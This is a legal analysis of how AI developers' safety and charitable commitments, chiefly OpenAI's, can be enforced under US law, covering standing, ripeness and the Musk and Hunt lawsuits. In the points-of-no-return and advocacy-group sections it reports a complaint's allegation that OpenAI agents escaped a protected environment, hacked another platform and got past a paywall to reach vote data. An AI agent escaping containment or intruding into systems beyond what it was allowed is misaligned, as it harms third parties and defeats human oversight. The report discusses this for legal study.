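# Enforcing AI Developers' Commitments Before Harm Becomes Irreversible

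## What AI developers have promised, and why the date of enforcement matters

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have made promises about how they will build them. OpenAI promised in its founding documents to work for the public and not for private gain. Several companies have promised to test new systems before release, stop at certain danger thresholds and report serious accidents to the authorities. In this report, a commitment is any such promise by an AI developer about safety or purpose, whether or not a court would enforce it.

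Some commitments have no legal force, and others are legally binding but still fail in court because of timing. A judge may dismiss a claim because nobody has been injured yet, or because the claimant waited too long. The time between too early and too late can be short, and it matters more for AI than for most products. A court can order a company to repay money years after the event, but it cannot recall an AI system that other people have already copied. Most of the disputes so far have arisen in the United States, many of them in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so nearly all the examples come from American law.

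### Six kinds of commitment, roughly by legal force

OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit's charter is about as binding a promise as an AI developer can make. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing for California's register of charities, includes its certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015, in which OpenAI declared itself "not organized for the private gain of any person" and its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its stated purposes. This creates a charitable trust, a duty to use assets only for the charitable purpose that the donors or the charter attached to them. The clause on property has no exceptions, but on openness OpenAI promised only that it "will seek to" release technology as open source "when applicable", which leaves a judge very little to enforce.

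A regulator can also require promises as a condition of letting a transaction proceed. In its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI agreed that a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Both sides agreed to take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court.

Contracts ordinarily bind only the parties who sign them. Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft settled in October 2025, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, Fortune (2025) reported. That includes any artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most mental tasks) once an independent panel has verified it. The companies thus left outsiders to decide a factual question that they might otherwise have fought over in court. But contract terms work only if the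 other party accepts them. Anthropic wanted to restrict the Pentagon's use of its models, including for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, and rivals accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had refused.

Legislators can make developers' promises legally binding. Before 2026, according to Brookings, the governance of the most advanced AI rested largely on voluntary commitments. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since the start of 2026, requires any developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish and follow a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do at stated thresholds. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. The maximum penalty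 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. OpenAI's nonprofit valued its 26% stake in the company at about $130 billion in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. That implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company, or 500,000 times the maximum fine for a violation. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a federal customer could in principle negotiate a contract that overrides a state safety duty.

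Developers had safety frameworks before the statute, and they still write their own. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it committed to assessing each new model in four categories (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning a risk tier from one to three in each. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers for any major OpenAI release between June and September. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges at least three violations of the California law. OpenAI is "confident" that it complies, and points to evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that policy has no assessment for loss of control.

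In California, a statute now backs the promises in a developer's published framework, but the developer chooses those promises and may change them. Senate Bill 53 gives the developer 30 days to publish a material modification and the reasons for it, so for up to a month the public may be reading a policy that the company has already dropped.

The weakest commitments are public pledges. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) affirmed eight principles at the White House, including internal and external testing for a list of risks. The companies signed no contract with anyone who could sue, and no legislature had made the principles binding.

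### How a pledge becomes a consumer representation

Even a voluntary pledge can have legal consequences, because American law forbids companies to mislead their customers. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), an article from the week of the White House event, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act on broken pledges. If a company says publicly that it does something and then fails to do it, the FTC may treat the statement as a false or misleading claim to consumers, whether it appeared in a privacy policy, a blog post or a speech. States have nearly identical powers under their own laws on unfair and deceptive practices.

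This argument also applies to voluntary promises. The FTC brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. It also challenged companies that claimed to follow the advertising industry's own code. Vague wording does not necessarily protect a company, because the agency considers express and implied claims together and asks what net impression they would leave on a reasonable consumer.

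Using deception law to enforce these pledges has limits. Many of the 2023 pledges used words such as "developing" and "prioritizing", or described what the companies were already doing, so they are hard to prove false. Most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have had few chances to test the reasoning. The theory also protects the truth of a statement more than the conduct behind it, so a developer that openly withdraws its pledge to test is no longer deceiving people about the future.

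California has since written part of the theory into law with Senate Bill 53, which bans materially false or misleading statements by a developer about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. In mid-November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), announced a suit alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News, in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), described the accusation as one of deceptive safety claims. The case is only weeks old, but it should show much more clearly than the privacy settlements how far a safety statement binds the company that makes it.

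### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

Many of the disputes concern OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with pledges of $1 billion (Murray and Andhov, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, 2026). In its 2017 charity registration, OpenAI described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. It explained that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and that no existing legal structure let it raise the capital while serving its mission. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came before their returns. Musk had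 left the nonprofit's board in February 2018.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI at first and more than $13 billion over time. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Within five days, under pressure from Microsoft and the staff, Altman was back and most of the board had been replaced. This is discouraging for anyone relying on governance promises, because the nonprofit had the legal power it was supposed to have and still could not make its decision stand.

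By the autumn of 2024 OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. It completed a recapitalisation instead on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The recapitalisation removed the profit caps. The nonprofit had been entitled to all profits above the cap, and now has its 26% and a warrant for more shares if the price rises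 more than tenfold after 15 years.

Accounts differ on how this affected the original promise. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of the board in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressed that the nonprofit remains in control. Murray and Andhov accept that it does formally, but consider the company in practice a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. No court has settled the question. In May 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit found only that he had sued too late.

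### Four points of no return

A point of no return is the date after which no court order could undo the result of a breach. AI commitments have at least four such points, some more final than others.

One is the transfer of assets or control. When OpenAI was still planning to remove its nonprofit from control, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* warned the two attorneys general that they would also lose their power to protect the charity's purpose. Judges can unwind a deal, so this is the easiest of the four to reverse, but unwinding gets harder with every outside investor who buys in. Murray and Andhov noted that in May 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

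The release or theft of model weights is much harder to undo. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. They are stored as a file, and whoever has the file has the model. A judge can punish the person who leaked it, but no court order can remove the copies from thousands of machines in dozens of countries.

The next stage is when a dangerous system goes into use, which can happen without any release. Senate Bill 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, and treats extensive use inside the company separately. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked into another company's platform, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*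 (2026). A promise to test "before release" would not have covered those agents. A developer can usually switch off a system that it runs itself, so a court order may still help at this stage if the system has not already acted on the outside world.

Physical harm is the last and clearest example. The California statute sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Compensation cannot bring back the dead, and it may not cover the property damage. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite Anthropic's share-offering documents, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Harm is irreparable when money paid later cannot make up for it, and a claimant who wants a quick order usually has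 to show such harm.

### The timing condition

If a claimant sues too early, the dispute is not yet ripe, meaning concrete enough for a court to decide. The plaintiffs in the July-escape complaint run this risk. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that they want a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, largely because of a catastrophe that has not happened. Their complaint does open with cyberattacks that have already occurred.

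The legal deadline for a claim may come from a statute of limitations, which fixes a period for filing, or from laches, the defence that an unreasonable delay has harmed the other side. A claimant who meets that deadline can still be too late if the point of no return has passed and there is nothing left to save. The enforcement window runs from the first day a court could hear the claim to the legal deadline or the point of no return, whichever comes first.

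For the point of no return there is a simple test:

D + P + O < T

D is the time from the breach to its discovery. P is the time it takes to prepare and file a case, and O is the time it takes to obtain an effective order. T is the time from the breach to the point of no return. An order that a higher court suspends during an appeal is not effective, so the wait for that appeal belongs in O. Here is an invented case, in days:

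- Day 0: a developer starts using a model internally without the outside tests it promised, and plans to publish the weights on day 100 (T = 100).
- Day 60: an employee reveals the omission (D = 60), and a claimant files 21 days later (P = 21).
- Day 109: the judge forbids publication (O = 28), but 60 + 21 + 28 = 109, and the weights have been public for nine days.

Discovery ten days sooner would have saved the case with one day to spare. But the claimant could not have known that. Developers usually keep T secret, and they can shorten it by releasing earlier.

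Real cases have been slower. According to the nonprofits' complaint, OpenAI discovered the July 2026 escape only days after it happened. California's attorney general announced an investigation in August. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) dates the subpoena to the end of September, and the lawsuit followed in mid-November. D was a matter of days and P was about four months. For the platform that the agents hacked, T was close to zero because the damage came almost at the same time as the breach, so the lawsuit can only protect against the next incident.

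If the breach is itself the point of no return, T is zero and the condition holds only if D is negative, meaning the enforcer learns of the act before it happens. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California requires 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, so D is −21, which leaves 21 days for P and O together. Delaware's review of OpenAI's recapitalisation took 384 days, and it was in time only because OpenAI waited for the review to end before closing the deal.

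## Finding someone with the right to sue

A court order can come in time only if someone has standing, the right to bring that particular claim. The people who learn of a breach first often lack it. An engineer who sees her company skip a promised test, for example, cannot sue merely because she knows about it. State attorneys general can usually sue, but they may be unaware of the breach, busy or unconvinced. Everyone else needs a legal connection to the promise, and American courts accept different connections for donors, directors, shareholders, customers and contract partners.

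### Donors

A donor normally cannot sue over how a charity spends a gift, because the money now belongs to the charity. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, traced the history of this rule in her ruling of 15 January 2026, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise judge-made law, wrote in 1959 that an attorney general, a co-trustee or a person with a "special interest" could sue to enforce a charitable trust. It excluded the settlor (the person who created the trust) and the settlor's heirs. In *Hart v. Los Angeles County* (1968), for example, the California Court of Appeal held that a donor's heir had no standing to enforce the terms of a gift.

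Donors can gain the right to sue by attaching conditions to their gifts. In L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation (2005), a donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. If the university failed to meet the conditions, the money would pass to another California medical school. UCLA took the money, never hired a qualified person for the chair, and then argued that only the attorney general could sue. The Court of Appeal let the donor sue. In 2012 the American Law Institute also changed its rule, adding the settlor, the person who creates a trust, to those who may enforce a charitable trust.

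The donor must still prove that a trust exists, which requires an intention to create one, property to put in it and a charitable purpose. An ordinary donor would struggle to prove the purpose. Under the Restatement, a gift for an organisation's general purposes creates no trust, while a gift to the same organisation "to support medical research" does. Someone who gave OpenAI money in 2016 without specifying a purpose probably has no trust to enforce.

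### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, most of it in quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and most of the rest as office rent until September 2020. He says he gave it on the condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers was treating the whole case as dependent on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust. If they had, she was inclined to block OpenAI's restructuring, and if they had not, Musk had no standing.

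OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the newer rule on settlors. The judge answered that the California Supreme Court had made the 1959 Restatement part of state law, and that California courts have since relied on the updated version. She added that Musk had a special interest in any case, because he kept a right to advise on his gifts and had some evidence that they came with conditions. OpenAI also wanted Delaware law to decide who may sue, since it is incorporated there. The judge applied California law because OpenAI built up its charitable assets in California and does most of its work there.

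OpenAI's other objection was that Musk had never paid it directly. His early gifts went through YC.org, a charity that collected money for OpenAI until OpenAI obtained its own tax exemption. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction at once and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The fund owns the money and has no legal duty to follow the recommendation. OpenAI therefore argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in the money before it reached OpenAI. It relied on Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund (2022), in which a federal appeals court rejected a donor's complaint about his fund's fees.

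Gonzalez Rogers thought OpenAI was reading that case too broadly. Pinkert had sued his own fund over fees, a side issue, and had never reserved any say over them. Musk was suing the charity that received his money, over conditions he said he had placed on that money. He had also used his right to recommend where it went, and neither side could name an occasion when an intermediary had failed to pass it on. She also gave the practical reason that the opposite rule would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

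The ruling helps anyone who gives through such a fund, but it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law and binds no other court. It decided only that Musk could go to trial, because the evidence on whether he had attached his two conditions was mixed. The trial did not settle that question because an advisory jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Nobody yet knows whether emails between founders are enough to create a trust, so a signed letter stating the condition on the day of the gift would be much safer.

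### Directors of the charity

Directors have a firmer right to sue than donors, at least in California. The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths there since 1914. In 1961 a majority of its 26 trustees voted to seek approval for it as a conventional medical school and to drop "osteopathic" from its name. Three trustees sued the other 23. The attorney general had not given them permission to sue in the state's name, and he told the court that the changes would not harm the public interest.

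Traynor (1964), in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, wrote for the majority of the California Supreme Court that the three trustees could sue without the attorney general's permission. Trustees are few, the law already makes them responsible for the charity's affairs, and they are in the best position to discover a breach that an attorney general may never hear of. Traynor also thought that this attorney general had applied the wrong test. A charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, so using them for something else is a breach even if the public benefits. This could matter for OpenAI, because a director could show that a restructuring departs from the charter even if an attorney general sincerely believes it is good for the state.

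Traynor also held that the three trustees could sue before the college changed, to stop a breach that the majority had only threatened. An enforcer needs that right when the breach itself cannot be undone.

Few people have standing, though. In *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), the California Court of Appeal limited it to the attorney general and people with a "special and definite interest" in the charity, such as a trustee, not sympathetic outsiders.

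A director also has to stay in office long enough to file. Most of the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman was gone within five days. A director who sues before being removed is better protected. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Maintaining Standing* cites a 2019 California appeal decision, Summers v. Colette, in which a director who had already sued over another director's alleged self-dealing kept her standing after the board removed her. A dissenting director may therefore lose her chance to sue on the day the majority votes her out, well before any legal deadline.

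The right to sue is less certain in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. When Traynor listed the states that let trustees or other interested people sue, he cited one Delaware case, Cannon v. Stephens, but he introduced it with "see also", which lawyers use to signal indirect support. Gonzalez Rogers avoided the problem by applying California law to a Delaware nonprofit. A dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation would have good reason to file in California and rely on her reasoning, though OpenAI would have reason to contest it again.

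### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, as is Anthropic. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. Only shareholders can sue directors over that balance. Under section 365 of *Public Benefit Corporations* in the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to members of the public based on their interest in the public benefit. People whom a dangerous model might harm therefore cannot sue on this basis, even if the certificate names a benefit to humanity.

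Most shareholders cannot use it either. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. For a company worth $500 billion, that is:

2% × $500 billion = $10 billion

Fudan University put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in the spring of 2026, which raises the value of the stake needed to sue to about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each held more than a quarter of the shares after the 2025 recapitalisation, so either could sue alone. But the Foundation already chooses the directors, and Microsoft invested for a return. Employees and smaller investors would have to band together to sue the company that determines what their shares are worth.

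If a company's shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need to own only 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a $500 billion company, that lowers the threshold from 2% of the shares to 0.0004%. A pension fund could easily meet it, and so could 200 people with $10,000 each. This may soon matter, because Anthropic filed an amended registration statement for a share offering on 10 November 2026 and OpenAI has also been preparing to go public. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs cite Anthropic's filing in their complaint.

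Smaller shareholders may once have been able to avoid the threshold by suing for themselves. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied it to derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and did not mention suits that shareholders bring in their own right. The current section covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action". In a derivative suit, the plaintiff must also have held shares when the directors made the disputed decision, so someone who buys $2 million of stock after a listing cannot use one to challenge a safety promise that the company dropped the year before.

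Even when shareholders can sue, the legal standard favors directors. Directors satisfy their duty if they were informed and had no personal stake in the decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. A board that reads a safety report, discusses it and releases the model anyway will usually meet this standard. If the directors had no conflict of interest, a failure to balance competing interests properly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, which makes it easier for a company to shield them from damages. The certificate of incorporation can provide otherwise, so a developer that wanted to be held to its mission could adopt a stricter rule.

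### Users and advocacy groups

California's Unfair Competition Law covers far more promises, because it bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Under the "unlawful" part, a claimant can sue over a breach of another law. A group could try this with the duties in Senate Bill 53, the state's AI safety statute, though a developer would answer that the legislature left its penalties to the attorney general. Private claimants can win an injunction or get their money back, but not damages, and only public officials can collect civil penalties.

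Until 2004, anybody could sue under this law on behalf of the general public. Lawyers used it to sue small businesses without a client who had lost anything, and voters responded by passing Proposition 64. Since then, private claimants have had to show an actual injury and that they lost money or property because of the practice. *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (Evans, 2023) explains what that means in practice, including the rule from *Kwikset*, a 2011 case about door locks.

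The buyers in Kwikset had paid for locksets with an allegedly false "Made in U.S.A." label. Although the locks worked, the California Supreme Court held that the buyers had lost money, because they would not have bought the locks, or not at that price, if the label had been accurate. An "identifiable trifle" of loss is enough, but the claimant in a case about false statements must have relied on the statement.

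By that reasoning, someone has a claim if they bought a chatbot subscription because the developer promised outside safety tests that never took place. The subscriber would have to show that the promise affected the purchase, and few people read a safety framework before they subscribe. Free users paid nothing, so they would have to show some other economic loss.

Advocacy groups usually buy nothing from the companies they oppose, so they depend on the rule in Aetna. The California Medical Association, which represents more than 37,000 doctors, objected to an Aetna policy that penalised doctors for referring patients outside the insurer's network. Its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a guide for doctors, dealing with Aetna on members' behalf and writing to two state regulators. Aetna argued that the association had lost nothing because it had chosen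 to spend that time.

The California Supreme Court unanimously sided with the association, reasoning that salaried time has value and that staff cannot spend the same hours fighting a policy and doing the organisation's other work. Evans limited the rule in three ways. The organisation must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be separate from the lawsuit and any preparation for it. Injuries to the organisation's members do not give it standing under this rule.

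The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 will have to pass this test. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The cost of researching the complaint will not help them, so each would do well to show work it would have done without a lawsuit, such as advising the public about rogue agents or complaining to regulators, and what it put aside to do that work.

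The direct victims of an incident would find it easier to show that they have the right to sue. The nonprofits' complaint mentions agents that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. An organisation that pays staff to repair its systems after such an intrusion has lost money, so it needs no special theory to show harm. But victims often want compensation, and may settle without asking for any change in how the developer tests its models.

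Federal courts are stricter about when advocacy groups can sue. A claimant there needs an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Evans had drawn on federal decisions that accepted an organisation's diverted resources as such an injury. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court narrowed those decisions in FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, holding that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against a defendant's actions. The ruling does not change California's statute, but it gives groups a strong reason to file in state court and developers a reason to argue that state judges should follow the ruling.

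### Contract partners, intended beneficiaries and relators

A party to a contract can sue to enforce it without showing an interest in a charity or the kind of loss Proposition 64 requires, but that party may not want to sue. In its 2019, 2021 and 2023 agreements with Microsoft, OpenAI stated that the deals would not breach its obligations to anyone else. If that was false, the contract claim belongs to Microsoft, which had the least reason to bring it.

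Musk had no written contract with OpenAI, and at first claimed an implied one. In October 2025, the judge made him choose between that claim and one for unjust enrichment, and he chose unjust enrichment. He therefore also lost his claim that Microsoft had interfered with the contract, which depended on the implied contract claim. The judge also dismissed his separate unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft, because Microsoft had received nothing directly from him.

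An outsider can sometimes enforce a contract between two other parties. In Goonewardene v. ADP (2019), the California Supreme Court asked whether the outsider would in fact benefit from the contract, whether a motivating purpose of the parties was to provide that benefit, and whether a suit by the outsider would fit what the parties reasonably expected. A resident who wanted to enforce OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the California attorney general could probably show a benefit, but would find it much harder to show that OpenAI and the attorney general expected 39 million Californians to be able to sue over it. A sentence in the contract naming who may enforce it would remove most of the doubt.

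The remaining possibility is to sue as a relator, a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue in the state's name. A relator relies on the attorney general's standing and so needs no stake in the charity. However, the attorney general can refuse, and applying adds to the preparation time before any case begins. The trustees in Holt were not relators, so the court had to decide whether they could sue on their own account.

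### Should more people be able to sue?

There are good reasons to limit who can sue. Even a hopeless lawsuit costs the defendant money, so a broad right to sue rewards people who file to extract a settlement, as happened in California before 2004. Dissenting in Holt, Justice McComb argued that the legislature had made the attorney general alone responsible for correcting a charity's departures from its purpose. He also saw no reason to let a minority of a board reopen the majority's decisions.

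Many claimants can also make conflicting demands, as they did in suits against the frontier developers in the autumn of 2026. The nonprofits, as Swenson reported, want a judge to halt new models. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". A company could obey both an order to stop and an order not to collude, since obeying a judge is not an agreement with a rival. Settlement would be more awkward, because a joint promise to slow down might end the nonprofits' case but give the users evidence for theirs.

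Traynor argued that the fear of harassment is a weak reason to keep trustees from suing, because they are few and already responsible for the charity. He also required trustees who sue to bring the attorney general into the case, so that one court could hear both and settle the matter once. His argument is convincing for directors and nearly as convincing for donors who attached conditions to their gifts, since there are few of them too.

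It is weaker for advocacy groups, since anyone can found one. Aetna raised the example of a group called "Californians for Fair Competition" that campaigns briefly and then claims standing over almost anything. Evans answered that such a group would struggle to prove a real mission apart from its lawsuits. That is probably true, but gathering the evidence takes time. The California Medical Association sued in July 2012. Eleven years later, the Supreme Court had decided only that there was enough evidence of standing for the case to go on, not whether Aetna's policy was lawful.

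An AI developer can pass a point of no return in far less time than that. A claimant whose standing is open to dispute may be right about the breach and still run out of time to enforce the commitment while lawyers argue about who may sue. A director with a clear right to sue, or a contract that names who can enforce it, is therefore more useful than a large coalition with a plausible argument that it has standing.

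| Claimant | Commitment the claimant could enforce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Donor who attached conditions | The condition on the gift | Proving that the gift carried it |
| Donor who attached none | Probably none | A general gift creates no trust |
| Director of the charity | The charitable purpose | Losing the seat before filing; uncertain Delaware law |
| Shareholder, unlisted public benefit corporation | The duty to balance profit and public benefit | Owning 2%, or $10 billion of a $500 billion company |
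| Shareholder, listed public benefit corporation | The duty to balance profit and public benefit | Courts defer to informed directors without conflicts |
| Paying user | A public safety claim | Proving reliance on the claim |
| Advocacy group | A promise whose breach is an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | Proving mission spending separate from the lawsuit |
| Contract party | The terms of the contract | Little incentive to enforce safety terms |
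| Outside beneficiary of a contract | Terms meant to benefit that person | Proving that the parties intended the benefit and would expect the suit |
| Relator | The charitable purpose | Getting the attorney general's permission |

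## Suing before the harm has happened

A claimant with the right connection to a promise can still file too early. Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff's injury has happened or is imminent, and most of the injuries that critics of AI developers fear meet neither condition. The US Supreme Court has stated two standards for imminence, one much harder to satisfy than the other.

### How close a future injury must be

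The strict version comes from Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the US government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The plaintiffs often spoke to people the government might target, but could not show that it had intercepted any of their calls. Five of the nine justices ruled that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that this one depended on too many steps. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law rather than another, get approval from the surveillance court, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications and pick up a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs had paid to fly abroad and talk in person. The majority held that people cannot create standing by spending money out of fear of a harm that is not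 certainly impending.

A long chain of likely events can be unlikely as a whole. If each of five independent steps has a 70% chance, the chance of all five is:

0.7^5 ≈ 0.17

The justices didn't do this calculation, but it shows why they distrust long chains of events. An AI catastrophe also requires several steps: a developer has to train a dangerous model, its safeguards have to fail, somebody (or the model itself) has to use the dangerous ability, and the attack has to work.

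The softer version comes from Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus (2014). An anti-abortion group wanted to tell voters that certain members of Congress had supported taxpayer-funded abortion. Ohio made it a crime to lie about a candidate, and one congressman, Steve Driehaus, had already filed a complaint against the group under that law. All nine justices let the group challenge the law, although nobody had prosecuted the group. They said that a future injury is enough if it is certainly impending or if there is a "substantial risk" of it.

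The Court has never said how large a substantial risk must be. Plaintiffs have done best when little more had to happen for them to be injured. In Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms (2010), farmers could sue over the government's approval of genetically engineered alfalfa because its genes might spread to their fields, and they would have to pay for tests even if the genes did not spread. In 2018 a federal appeals court let customers of the shoe retailer Zappos sue after hackers stole their data, although nobody had yet misused it. A platform that AI agents have already hacked is in a similar position if the developer is still running the same kind of test. Someone who fears a pandemic from a model that does not yet exist is in a position much closer to that of the plaintiffs in Clapper.

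The Supreme Court explained in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) that a serious enough risk of future harm can support an injunction but not, by itself, damages. That suits an enforcer who wants to stop a release rather than collect money afterward.

### Whether the dispute is ripe

Even when a plaintiff faces a real threat, the case may be unripe, meaning it is too early for a court to decide. The usual test comes from Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner (1967). Drug makers challenged a federal rule, not yet enforced against anyone, that required them to print a drug's generic name every time its brand name appeared on a label or advertisement. The Supreme Court considered whether the issue was fit for a court to decide and what hardship the companies would suffer by waiting. The issue was fit because the rule was final and its legality did not depend on further facts. Waiting would have been a hardship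 because the companies had to reprint their labels at once or risk prosecution.

On the same day, the Court turned away a challenge by cosmetics makers in Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner. The rule they challenged let officials suspend a company's certification if it refused to admit inspectors. Nobody yet knew whether or why inspectors would seek entry, and a company that refused them could challenge its suspension in court.

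By this test, a judge could probably decide whether a developer may release a finished model without the outside tests it promised by contract. The text of the promise is fixed, the release has a date, and if the developer is about to publish the weights, waiting would make the case pointless. A judge could not yet decide whether the developer will have adequate safeguards for a model it plans to train in two years, because neither the model nor the safeguards exist.

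### Tamlyn Hunt against OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who had spent two years trying to get state legislators to regulate AI, tested the federal rules in 2025. Representing himself, he sued OpenAI in the federal court in Honolulu on 6 May. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he explained that he wanted to make OpenAI keep its products out of Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had itself endorsed, including a return to its promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research.

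Hunt claimed that ChatGPT was a defectively designed product, that OpenAI had designed it negligently and failed to warn of its risks, and that ChatGPT was a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. He also relied on the public trust doctrine, which in Hawaii obliges the state to protect natural resources. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI answered that Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury, that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that he was raising questions of policy.

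In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed Hunt's complaint for lack of standing on 17 September, 134 days after he first sued. Hunt had written that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. The judge italicised both words and found that these possible harms were too speculative under *Clapper* and would affect Hunt no more than any other resident. Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety set him apart, but the judge found no case in which expertise alone had given anyone standing in federal court.

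Hunt also did not explain how the order he wanted would prevent the harms he feared, because it would have bound only OpenAI, and other companies could have kept operating comparable systems in Hawaii. He cited Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases even though nobody knew how much regulating them would reduce global warming. The judge said that case was different because Congress had given people a right to bring that type of challenge, and no statute gave Hunt a similar right. A legislature that wants early lawsuits over AI could therefore help by giving people a right to a particular procedure, such as seeing test results before a release.

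The judge rejected the public trust claim for good, because that doctrine binds governments and not private companies, but let Hunt amend the other four claims. Hunt had also lost his chance of an early order, because the request he made on the first day lapsed when he amended his complaint two weeks later, and he did not file it again. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reported that on 9 October a federal judge in Hawaii told OpenAI to respond to a new request, in an unnamed case that matches Hunt's.

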